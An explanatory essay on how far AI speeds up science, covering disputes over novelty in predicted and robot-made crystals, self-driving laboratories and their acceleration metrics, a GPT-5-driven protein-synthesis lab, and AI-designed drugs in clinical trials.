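The positions of the bright lines therefore give the distances between layers, and their strengths depend on which atoms sit where. To identify a product, the chemist usually starts from a model structure, calculates its pattern, and adjusts the model until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. This procedure, called *Rietveld refinement*, can produce a good fit even when the model is wrong.

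It is easy to go wrong when two elements can occupy the same positions. If metals A and B alternate in a row, the pattern repeats every two atoms. If they are scattered at random, every position looks on average like the same blend of A and B, so the pattern repeats every atom. With the usual X-rays (1.54 ångströms) and layers 2 ångströms apart, both versions give a line 45° from the direction of the beam. Only the ordered version, with its 4-ångström repeat, gives another line at 22°. Chemists call this a superlattice line. In a simple alternating row, its strength relative to the main lines is roughly

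((Z_A − Z_B) / (Z_A + Z_B))²,

where Z is the number of electrons in each atom. For molybdenum (42) and iridium (77) this is about 9%, which is easy to see. For iron (26) and cobalt (27) it is 0.04%, which would vanish in the noise.

DFT databases contain only the ordered version of a compound, because the calculation needs a whole atom of one element in each position. A program that compares a measured diffraction pattern with such a database can match the main lines, fail to detect that the weak lines are missing, and report a new ordered compound when the sample is actually a known compound with a disordered structure.

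Heat makes this more likely. The databases give energies at absolute zero, but the high temperature in a furnace favours disorder. When two elements share a set of positions equally, random mixing lowers the free energy by kT · ln 2 per position (k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature), or about 76 meV at 1,000 °C. In a compound such as Hf₂MoIr, where half the atoms could mix, that is 38 meV per atom, more than the 12 meV per atom by which one database lists the ordered version as stable. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) report that they made Hf₂MoIr and did not find the line that would show molybdenum and iridium in order.

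### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders with little human help. Software picks recipes, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and other software analyzes the diffraction patterns and proposes new recipes after a failure. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team only cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. People often assume that the robot was making GNoME's crystals because the two papers appeared on the same day and share authors.

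Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days and later worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others on a full reanalysis. He told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at a "completely novice human level" and had misidentified some products. The critics' larger objection was that, by their count, about two thirds of the claimed compounds were probably ordered versions of materials that chemists already knew in disordered form. Most of the rest had also appeared in the literature, and the critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered nothing new. Susan Latturner of Florida State University added that many of the patterns from supposedly different products were identical, as expected from slight variants of the same material.

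Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. This left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. The team re-examined the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40. For the other four, diffraction alone could not show whether the target was present. Referees assessed the reanalysis. The team also explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and the original paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated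 synthesis of inorganic materials*.

The corrected paper counts a target as made if the sample contains it in ordered or partly disordered form, and by that standard the robot made 63% of its targets. Palgrave and Schoop asked whether the product was a material nobody had reported, and a known disordered compound fails that test however well the robot made it. The correction mostly settles whether the robot made its targets, though the team did the re-examination itself. The team also largely concedes that the products were not new.

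In the corrected supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list any earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for each target. The A-Lab reportedly made 82% of the 44 targets with such a report, but only 4 of the 13 without one. Thirteen is a small sample, but the difference suggests that the overall success rate is a poor guide to how often the robot would make a truly unknown compound, since earlier chemists had already shown that most of the 44 compounds, or something very like them, could exist.

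Software could do part of the novelty check. An automated search in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* found close matches in the experimental archive for all 43 A-Lab compounds it examined, within a few seconds. Deciding whether a close match is the same material still takes judgement. For one garnet of yttrium, indium and gallium, for example, the match was a similar garnet without indium.

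### MatterGen's test compound

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, proposes crystal structures likely to have a property the user specifies. To test it, the developers asked for a material that strongly resists compression, chose TaCr₂O₆ from its proposals, and had it made. They reported that the product was a disordered version with the same ratio of tantalum to chromium.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the developers had made a compound known since 1971, in which tantalum and chromium share positions in equal parts. The compound was in the database that the developers used to check for novelty. The two published structures look different, but after one is rotated by 90 degrees, their atoms sit in the same places to within the measurement error. The developers also got the composition wrong because their refinement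 assumed that the atoms do not vibrate. This is impossible, and an error in vibration shifts the estimated proportions of the elements. When Juelsholt refitted their data with realistic vibrations, he got 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, which is closer to the known compound than to the predicted one. He acknowledges that this figure could also be off, because the developers did not describe their instrument.

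His charge that the program "predicts compounds from the training dataset" is a little too strong. Nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆, and chemists disagree about whether a new point in a known series of mixtures counts as a new material. It could count if it had a better property than its neighbours, but the sample's bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, was 169 gigapascals, lower than the old compound's 181. The developers had considered disorder. As *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) points out, MatterGen's workflow already included a step to match ordered structures with disordered ones, but it missed this case.

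It is hard to say how many other predictions have the same flaw. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) could match only 0.73% of a sample of GNoME's stable structures to a disordered parent in the experimental records. It treats this figure as a lower bound and cites other work suggesting that most of GNoME's structures are prone to disorder.

### A stricter test

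Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable, by melting the ingredients in an electric arc. They counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| New compound in a predicted ordered structure | 3 |
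| Predicted structure, but already reported or closely related to a reported compound | 3 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| Elements share positions, or any order is undetectable | 11 |
| Mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Product not identified | 4 |

The count of three may be somewhat low, since a compound that does not form in an arc furnace might form by a slower method. The team had tried to exclude known compounds beforehand but missed several. One of these, YSnCu, was in the experimental archive although the Materials Project labels it "theoretical", and the team found the original paper only in a later, more thorough search.

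Di Gianluca and colleagues cite two other tests. Gautier's team made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all at compositions no one had reported before, while Narayan's team made none of 15. Gautier's targets all came from one family of compounds whose chemistry specialists understand well, which may explain the difference.

A program that estimates the chance of disorder from the formula alone would have helped screen targets in Florida. It gave more than 50% for nine of the ten targets that turned into disordered relatives of the predicted compounds, and about 20% for the three new compounds. It would not have caught every failure, because some targets with an estimated chance of 1% separated into mixtures instead.

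### What cheap candidates are worth

Defenders of these systems can reasonably argue that a robot that makes most of its targets in 17 days saves labour even if the targets are not new, and that its failures can expose errors in the databases. The A-Lab's failure to make YbMoO₄, for instance, led the team to a faulty calculation for a well-known oxide. Three new compounds from 34 attempts may also be a good return when each attempt is quick and a chemist without a list would not know where to start. By Amdahl's law, though, adding to a list of 381,000 candidates does little for a laboratory that can test a few hundred a year, while ranking the list better could help a great deal.

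None of this evidence covers the last two steps. All three of the new Florida compounds contain platinum, which would make them expensive to manufacture whatever their properties. GNoME's list includes 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, and a useful follow-up would find out how many of them anyone has made, how many conduct as predicted, and whether any beats the materials that battery companies already use. An even fairer test would give two groups of chemists the same budget and goal, let only one group use the predictions, and have outside crystallographers identify the products. In 2025, MIT disowned a widely reported study by one of its students, which had claimed that AI raised the output of a materials company's scientists.

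## Self-driving laboratories

When software proposes more candidates than chemists can test, they can automate the testing. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and software uses the result to choose the next one. The A-Lab was a self-driving laboratory, although chemists disputed what it had made. Others work on battery electrolytes, solar cells, nanoparticles and proteins. Such a laboratory can need fewer experiments, because it chooses them well, and less human labour for each one, but neither saving necessarily makes the project shorter.

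### The loop

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes the work as a cycle. The software represents current knowledge in a model, selects an experiment and turns it into instructions for the machines. The machines run the experiment and measure the result, and the software then updates its model and selects the next experiment.

Suppose a chemist wants the temperature and concentration that give the highest yield. From a few early results, the software fits a statistical model that predicts the yield under untried conditions and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The model assumes that similar conditions give similar yields, so the uncertainty is small near past experiments and large far from them. A formula called the *acquisition function* uses the prediction and its uncertainty to score each possible experiment, and the laboratory runs the one with the highest score. This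 method is called *Bayesian optimisation*. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted method for self-driving laboratories, because it needs relatively few experiments.

A common acquisition function is *expected improvement*. If y* is the best yield so far, μ the predicted yield under new conditions and σ its uncertainty, then

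EI = (μ − y*) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y*)/σ,

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The result is the average gain over the best yield so far, counting a worse yield as a gain of zero.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. The model predicts 72% for conditions A, give or take 1 point, and 68% for conditions B, give or take 8. The expected improvement is 2.0 points for A and 2.3 for B. The laboratory therefore tries B, even though its predicted yield is below the current best, because it could be far better. The result reduces the uncertainty around B, so a different experiment will probably have a higher expected improvement next.

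Self-driving laboratories come in two main designs. Some connect pumps, valves, reactors and sensors in one compact device. Others place instruments at separate stations and have a robot carry samples between them. According to Lee and colleagues, compact devices are easier to control but usually suit only one kind of experiment, while stations can handle more complicated procedures but need more elaborate robotics and software.

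### Fewer experiments

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, explain the two usual measures of how well the software chooses. The *acceleration factor* is the number of experiments that a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number that the tested method needs. The *enhancement factor* compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

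AF = n_reference / n_tested, and EF(n) = y_tested(n) / y_reference(n).

If random search first reaches a yield of 80% on its 60th experiment and Bayesian optimisation does so on its 10th, the acceleration factor is 60/10, or 6. If the best yield from random search after 10 experiments is 64%, the enhancement factor at that point is 80/64, or 1.25.

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, only 40% of which had compared their performance with that of another method. The median acceleration factor was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100. The factor tended to be higher when there were more variables to adjust, because random search works poorly with many variables. The enhancement factor usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then fell, because random search eventually finds good conditions too.

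Most of these tests reused old data. The algorithm looked up results in an existing table instead of running experiments, so it could choose only conditions that were in the table. Of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, 19 come from such tests, 7 from computer models, and only 7 from new physical experiments.

The reported median is six times faster than random sampling, but the list also includes comparisons with regular grids, human experts and other algorithms. For the 19 entries that compare an algorithm with random search, the median is five times faster.

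Individual factors can depend heavily on how researchers count. Gongora's team optimised the toughness of a structure and got a factor of 18 when the target was the best result from a grid of experiments, but 56 when the target was the algorithm's own best result. Bateni's team got a factor of 37.5 because its algorithm needed only 4 rounds to beat the best of 150 evenly spread experiments on light-emitting particles. But the algorithm had already learned from those same 150 experiments, and the 4 rounds don't include them. The highest factor, 100, comes from a simulated campaign.

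The better comparisons still show a gain. In 2025 Wu's team used Bayesian optimisation to make gold nanoparticles with four optical properties, and random search did not achieve all four in 30 experiments. Shields and colleagues used data from earlier experiments to compare an optimiser with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they used knowledge of chemistry that the optimiser lacked. The optimiser was ahead on average by the 15th experiment, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions in the data, which none of the chemists found.

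### From experiments to days

The acceleration factor is based on the number of experiments, so it does not depend on how long each one takes. *Throughput* is separate: it is the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a week, and a robot can raise it even if it chooses experiments no better than chance. The length of a project depends on both, as well as on setup time.

Suppose a team wants a result in the top 1% of all possible results. Each random trial has a 99% chance of missing, so the chance that n trials all miss is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to one half at

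n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69.

With an acceleration factor of 6, the team needs about 12 trials. If each trial takes a day and both methods first need 30 days to build and test the equipment, random search takes 99 days and the algorithm takes 42, so the project runs 2.4 times faster.

| Conditions | Random search | Algorithm | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial a day, no set-up | 69 days | 12 days | 5.8 |
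| One trial a day, 30 days of set-up | 99 days | 42 days | 2.4 |
| Ten such searches on the same equipment | 720 days | 150 days | 4.8 |
| 12 trials at once each day, 30 days of set-up | 36 days | 42 days | 0.9 |

The third row shows why Adesiji and colleagues encourage laboratories to run long campaigns. They note that tests of self-driving laboratories often leave out the experiments needed to build the system and decide which conditions to search, and a laboratory makes up for those experiments only by using the system many times.

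In the last row, random search finishes first. It can start 12 trials together because it does not use earlier results, while an algorithm that chooses one trial at a time must wait a day for each result. In practice the software would choose several trials at once, but it would then have less information for each choice.

Counting experiments also ignores the resources each one uses. The preprint *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes dividing the information gained by the time, reagents or money spent. Under this measure, a failed experiment that rules out a large range of conditions can score higher than one that slightly improves the yield.

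### What sets the physical pace

Making and purifying a substance can take hours. Measuring it can take from seconds for a spectrum to years for stability in air, according to Canty, Bennett and colleagues in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*. When results come back slowly, the software has to propose several rounds of experiments before it receives the results of the first.

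A self-driving laboratory can instead use a stand-in for the slow result. One option is a *digital twin*, a detailed model of the experimental system that supplies simulated results until the real ones arrive. Another is a proxy measure. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, plan to estimate the tensile strength of printed metal from a quick hardness test and run the slow test only when the estimate is too uncertain. They warn that hardness is a poor guide if the metal breaks because of hidden pores, which the hardness test cannot detect. Their paper is a proposal and reports no results.

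Chemists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago met nearly every kind of delay when they automated a search for better battery liquids. They were working on flow batteries, which store energy in dissolved molecules, and wanted solvents in which the charged molecules would last. The better the solvent, the longer it takes to measure the decay. Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the path to autonomy*, describe the four ways they tried to do it:

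- *Electron paramagnetic resonance* detects the charged molecules directly and reliably, but it handles one sample at a time. An earlier study of 15 combinations had taken four months.
- *Nuclear magnetic resonance* detects the products of decay. A robot could load 120 tubes, but each reading took 3 to 5 minutes and fast-changing samples needed frequent readings, so the team struggled to follow more than 10 at once. People also had to interpret the complicated spectra.
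- *Gas chromatography* separates the products. Each sample took 15 minutes, and air leaked in where the needle had pierced the seal. The team had to keep preparing fresh vials, and one test needed 500 injections over 50 days.
- *Optical absorption* tracks the solution's colour, which fades as the charged molecules decay. It gives less chemical detail, but a plate reader can measure hundreds of small wells together.

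The team chose the optical method, but air passed through the film that sealed the plates. They bought another reader, placed it in a box filled with nitrogen and paired it with a pipetting robot. Most commercial plates are made for water-based biology, and some battery solvents dissolved the plastic. Condensation on the seals distorted the readings. In one run, a misaligned robot picked up the whole plate.

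With two plate readers, the laboratory could eventually test 768 samples a week, compared with about one a week in the earlier study. Robertson and colleagues say that sourcing chemicals then became the ultimate limit on throughput. The search covered about 150 chemicals, and the team had to buy more than half of them, often from small suppliers, and remove the dissolved gas from each by hand.

The software helped less than the median study suggests. Its acceleration factor was only 2 to 3 compared with a well-designed random trial, and it fell further as the team ran out of untested chemicals. Bayesian optimisation relies on similar experiments giving similar results, but two solvents that differ by a single atom can behave completely differently. The team stopped while it was still finding promising solvents, because each new one had become too expensive to find.

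This is a single laboratory, and its materials were unusually hard to work with. A group working with proteins in water could have bought suitable plates and would not have needed the nitrogen. But Robertson and colleagues also describe chores that most laboratories share, such as restocking, checking the quality of chemicals, cleaning and waste disposal. Few self-driving laboratories have automated these chores, and this work grows with the number of experiments.

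### Laboratories run by language models

In standard Bayesian optimisation, people decide which variables the software may change and within what limits. A language model can also suggest ingredients that people didn't include. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested this on cell-free protein synthesis, in which an extract of broken-up bacteria makes a protein without living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab* reports that GPT-5 found a mixture that makes a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, compared with the previous record of $698. The new mixture also produced 27% more protein per litre.

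GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. A checking program rejected designs that the robots could not run. The robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory combined the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Only two of the 480 plates in the main experiment had a basic design flaw. GPT-5 also reported early on, in its laboratory notes, that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, and the staff changed several stock solutions to fix this. It proposed more than 20 new reagents. People bought those they could find, and several were in the best mixtures.

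The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months but completed only six rounds. A plate usually incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, so incubation was not the main delay. Smith and colleagues do not break down the rest of the time, but it included running up to 146 plates per round through the instruments, preparing reagents and improving the procedure. The last three rounds took two months.

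It is hard to say how much of the 40% saving to credit to GPT-5. Smith and colleagues did not run random search or Bayesian optimisation on the same equipment, so there is no acceleration factor. Between the third and fourth rounds, the staff improved the bacterial extract and changed the DNA. They also gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Costs then dropped sharply, but it is impossible to tell which change was responsible because they were all made at once.

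Part of the saving came from the standard procedure, which Ginkgo's staff wrote. It used less extract and DNA than the record mixture, and these two ingredients made up over 90% of the record mixture's cost. By the paper's figures, a litre of the new mixture costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the record mixture, and the extract and DNA account for about five sixths of the difference. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made more protein with less of these two ingredients.

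The plates were also an imperfect proxy for the 2-millilitre tubes used in the final comparison, because their small wells let in less oxygen. The cheapest mixture made 0.29 grams of protein per litre in the wells and 3.04 in the tubes, while another made 0.78 in the wells and 2.77 in the tubes. A laboratory that screens only in wells could therefore discard the mixture that works best in tubes. The team also tried to make twelve other proteins with one of its best mixtures and detected nine.

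Tests on software and recorded data suggest that language models are not yet dependable at choosing experiments. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gave agents a limited budget to request results, in batches, from six sets of published laboratory measurements. None of the ten combinations of agent and model was reliable over 180 trials. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on chemistry software and found that optimisation was one of the two hardest areas. The best model at optimisation ranked twelfth overall, so general skill at chemistry tasks is a poor guide to skill at choosing successive experiments.

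One possible reason is that some models barely use the results. Hur and Lee describe a 2025 test by Gupta and colleagues, who randomly shuffled the outcomes before returning them to the agents. An agent that learns from its experiments should then choose differently, but the agents' choices often stayed the same. They were presumably relying on what they already knew, which can give a good first round but little improvement afterwards. Hur and Lee therefore want to pass the agent's suggestions and the experimental results through a statistical model, which has to respond to the data. The models in Gupta's test are now old, and newer ones may do better.

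### More robots

Buying more machines speeds up a laboratory when samples are queuing for an instrument, but not when it is short of something else. At Argonne, more plate readers would not have made suppliers deliver sooner. OpenAI says that when a laboratory runs thousands of protein reactions, the cost of reagents becomes the limit, and extra robots would use up reagents faster.

More machines also cannot remove the wait when one experiment depends on the result of another. Suppose a battery liquid takes eight weeks to show whether it decays, and a team needs 12 experiments, each chosen using the previous result. The search takes 96 weeks. With enough equipment to test 12 liquids at once, the team might need only three batches and finish in 24 weeks. It would run 36 experiments instead of 12, because the software would have to choose all the liquids in a batch before seeing results from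 any of them. If the team could test 69 at once, it could pick them at random and have an even chance of finding one in the top 1% within eight weeks.

Parallel experiments can therefore replace some of the waiting, but the number needed rises steeply with the difficulty of the goal. A single random batch would need about 6,900 experiments for an even chance of a result in the top 0.01%. More robots can't shorten the search to less than eight weeks, because each test takes that long. A quicker test could, if it predicted which liquids last, but the team would have to run the eight-week test on some of them to check its predictions.

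## AI-designed drugs and clinical trials

Testing a new drug takes longer than almost any experiment in a self-driving laboratory. Some companies now use AI to design a molecule in a year or two, but they must then give it to patients and monitor the effects. This usually takes most of a decade, and the drug usually fails.

### From target to approval

Most drug projects start with a *target*, usually a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it, improve the best ones and test them in cells and animals until they have a *preclinical candidate*. After more safety tests, the company tries the drug in people. Phase 1 tests which doses are safe, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to help patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator,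 such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results.

*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the whole path at 10 to 15 years and reports that only 7.9% of the drugs that enter phase 1 win approval. For those that do, the trials and review take 10.5 years on average, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). The trade group BIO and its partners break both figures down by stage in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021):

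| Stage | Average length | Share that go on | Left of 1,000 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 520 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | 150 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | 87 |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% | 79 |

So far AI has mainly shortened the work that comes before the stages in this table. The head of Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, said in 2026 that finding a drug candidate traditionally takes about 4.5 years, while his company typically takes 13 months and once took 9. Such figures come from the companies themselves. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy, found no independent study across companies that confirms a specific reduction in time.

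Some of the time saved in early research comes from reorganising the laboratory. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs with AI. To meet the 24-hour target, the company also built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

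### What counts as an AI-designed drug

Regulators have no category for AI-designed drugs, and companies use the label loosely. A useful strict definition is that a drug is AI-designed if a machine-learning model proposed its molecular structure. Whether AI also found the drug's target is a separate question, and it matters more to whether the drug will work.

Rentosertib, from Insilico, easily meets the definition. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and which existing drugs can slow but not stop. One of Insilico's programs identified the protein TNIK as a target, and another generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to naming the candidate, and that the drug was safe in a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy participants.

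The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China and gave them one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Its primary endpoint, the main outcome a trial is designed to test, was safety. Researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took the largest single dose, 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

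Each group had only about 18 patients, so the result is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in the 60-milligram group ran from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres, which is 87.5 either way. If the placebo group's average was about equally uncertain, the difference of 119 millilitres has a margin of

√(87.5² + 87.5²) ≈ 124

millilitres either way, and the drug may have made no difference to lung capacity at all. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of side effects in all groups, but IntuitionLabs notes that only 67% of the 60-milligram group completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, four of whom were also taking an approved drug for the disease.

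A larger trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in phase 3. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the company wants to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, give them the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and measure yearly loss of lung capacity as the primary endpoint. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after its start "under favorable conditions". Insilico named the candidate in early 2021 after a year and a half of discovery, so on that schedule testing and review would take about nine years.

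Zasocitinib is a harder case. This psoriasis pill, which the Japanese company Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion, is much closer to approval, and BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* is typical of how the press describes it. But Nimbus designed it largely with physics-based software from the company Schrödinger. To compare molecules A and B, such software gradually turns A into B in a simulation, once inside the protein's pocket and once in water. The difference in binding energy is

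ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B, in the protein) − ΔG(A→B, in water).

If the calculated value for B is 1.4 kilocalories per mole lower than for A, B binds about ten times as tightly. The calculation is based on the forces between atoms and doesn't need to learn from past drugs, so by the strict definition zasocitinib is computer-designed but not AI-designed.

The evidence that zasocitinib works against psoriasis is strong. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* describes two phase 3 trials with a combined 1,801 patients. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, and about 30% had completely clear skin. In a separate trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application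 and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

Zasocitinib blocks the same protein, TYK2, as Sotyktu, which the FDA approved in 2022. Nimbus therefore used computation to make a better molecule for a target that other researchers had found. Generate:Biomedicines did the same with GB-0895, an asthma antibody it engineered with AI to block a protein that an approved antibody already blocks. GB-0895 entered phase 3 in December 2025, nine months before what Insilico calls the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Rentosertib will be a far better test than zasocitinib of whether AI can find new ways to treat a disease, though many reports will probably call zasocitinib the first AI-designed drug on the market if the FDA approves it.

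### Programmes that ended

AI-designed drugs have failed for much the same reasons as other drugs. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, is often described as the first to enter human trials. Exscientia, a British company, designed it in under 12 months, and its Japanese partner began phase 1 in January 2020. Two years later the partner dropped the drug because it had not met the study's criteria. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* adds that the drug's safety record was good, and that companies often drop drugs for commercial as well as scientific reasons.

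Several drugs proved safe enough but did not clearly help patients. BenevolentAI's software proposed the target of BEN-2293, a cream for eczema. In 2023 a trial with 91 adults found the cream safe, but it did not reduce itch or inflammation enough to meet the trial's goals. The company soon announced up to 180 job cuts. Verge Genomics used AI to choose its treatment for the nerve disease ALS, and used a protein in the blood as a proxy for nerve damage. The protein should have fallen if the drug was working, but it rose in patients who took it.

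Recursion's REC-994 shows how hard it can be to interpret a small trial. Researchers used image-analysis software to identify this existing compound as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, so AI found a use for it but didn't design it. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that the drug proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of an effect. IntuitionLabs gives a more hopeful result from the same trial, in which lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. Recursion ended the programme in May 2025.

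Drugs designed with good software can also harm patients. Schrödinger, the company behind the software used for zasocitinib, stopped developing its own cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the treatment led to two deaths in phase 1. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company set up to build on AlphaFold, had no failed trials by mid-2026 because it had not started any.

### Success rates by phase

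The main study of success rates is a 2024 paper by Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies. They found 75 AI-discovered drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their success rates. In phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, or about 87%, and in phase 2, 4 of 10 did.

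*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including how long it stays in the body and whether it causes harm. Phase 2 also tests whether acting on the drug's target helps people with the disease. On this reading, AI has become good at designing molecules that pass Phase 1 but has not yet improved the choice of targets.

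This is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for 21 of 24 runs from about 68% to 97%, which is above the usual industry range of 40% to 65%. For 4 of 10 it runs from 12% to 74%, so the true rate could be far below average or far above it. The comparison also depends on which average is used. Jayatunga and colleagues considered 40% close to the historical rate. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data firm PitchBook presented the same 40% as an improvement on an industry average of 29%. Even if the average is 29%, ten ordinary drugs would produce at least four successes about a third of the time.

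The phase 1 result is stronger statistically but may not be due to AI. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues object that most AI companies work on well-understood biology and familiar kinds of molecule, which are less likely to cause safety problems whether or not AI is used. Jayatunga and colleagues also counted old drugs being tested for new uses, and people have often taken such drugs safely for years. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the data came from company announcements, and companies have more reason to announce successes than failures.

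If the phase 1 advantage is real, though, it would lead to more approvals even without any improvement in phase 2. With 87% passing phase 1 and the industry's usual rates afterwards, 1,000 drugs would yield about 130 approvals instead of 79. This assumes that the extra drugs that pass phase 1 do as well in later phases as the others.

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* is a newer count that covers more drugs but does not update the success rates. Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented it at a cancer conference in 2026, and most of them declared no ties to companies. IntuitionLabs reports that they found 117 drugs from 63 companies, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and 8 had completed phase 2 by December 2025. The 8 out of 117 is not a 7% success rate, because "completed" means only that the trial had ended, and most of the other drugs were too early in testing to have finished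 phase 2. They also found that the median company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first phase 1 trial, including time spent hiring people and building software.

### Better predictions or more candidates

The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Jack Scannell and colleagues described this trend in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), and Scannell and others later found that the decline had stopped around 2010. The decline is puzzling because chemists learned to make and screen molecules far faster over the same decades. It happened partly because regulators became stricter and new drugs had to compete with the good drugs already available.

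Scannell and Jim Bosley offered a further explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Before a drug reaches patients, researchers test it on models of the disease, such as cells in a dish, mice or computer programs. The most important property of these models is their *predictive validity*, meaning how closely their results correlate with the effect in patients. Scannell and Bosley calculated that when good drugs are rare, raising this correlation by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

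A simplified version shows why. Suppose that candidates' true effects in patients follow a bell curve, and that a model scores each candidate with a correlation of ρ to its true effect. A company screens N candidates and picks the one with the best score. Its expected true effect, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

ρ · m(N),

where m(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. This number grows very slowly. It is 3.24 for a thousand draws and only 3.85 for ten thousand.

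| Correlation with the effect in patients | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

A company would have to screen more than 20 times as many candidates to gain as much as it would by raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5.

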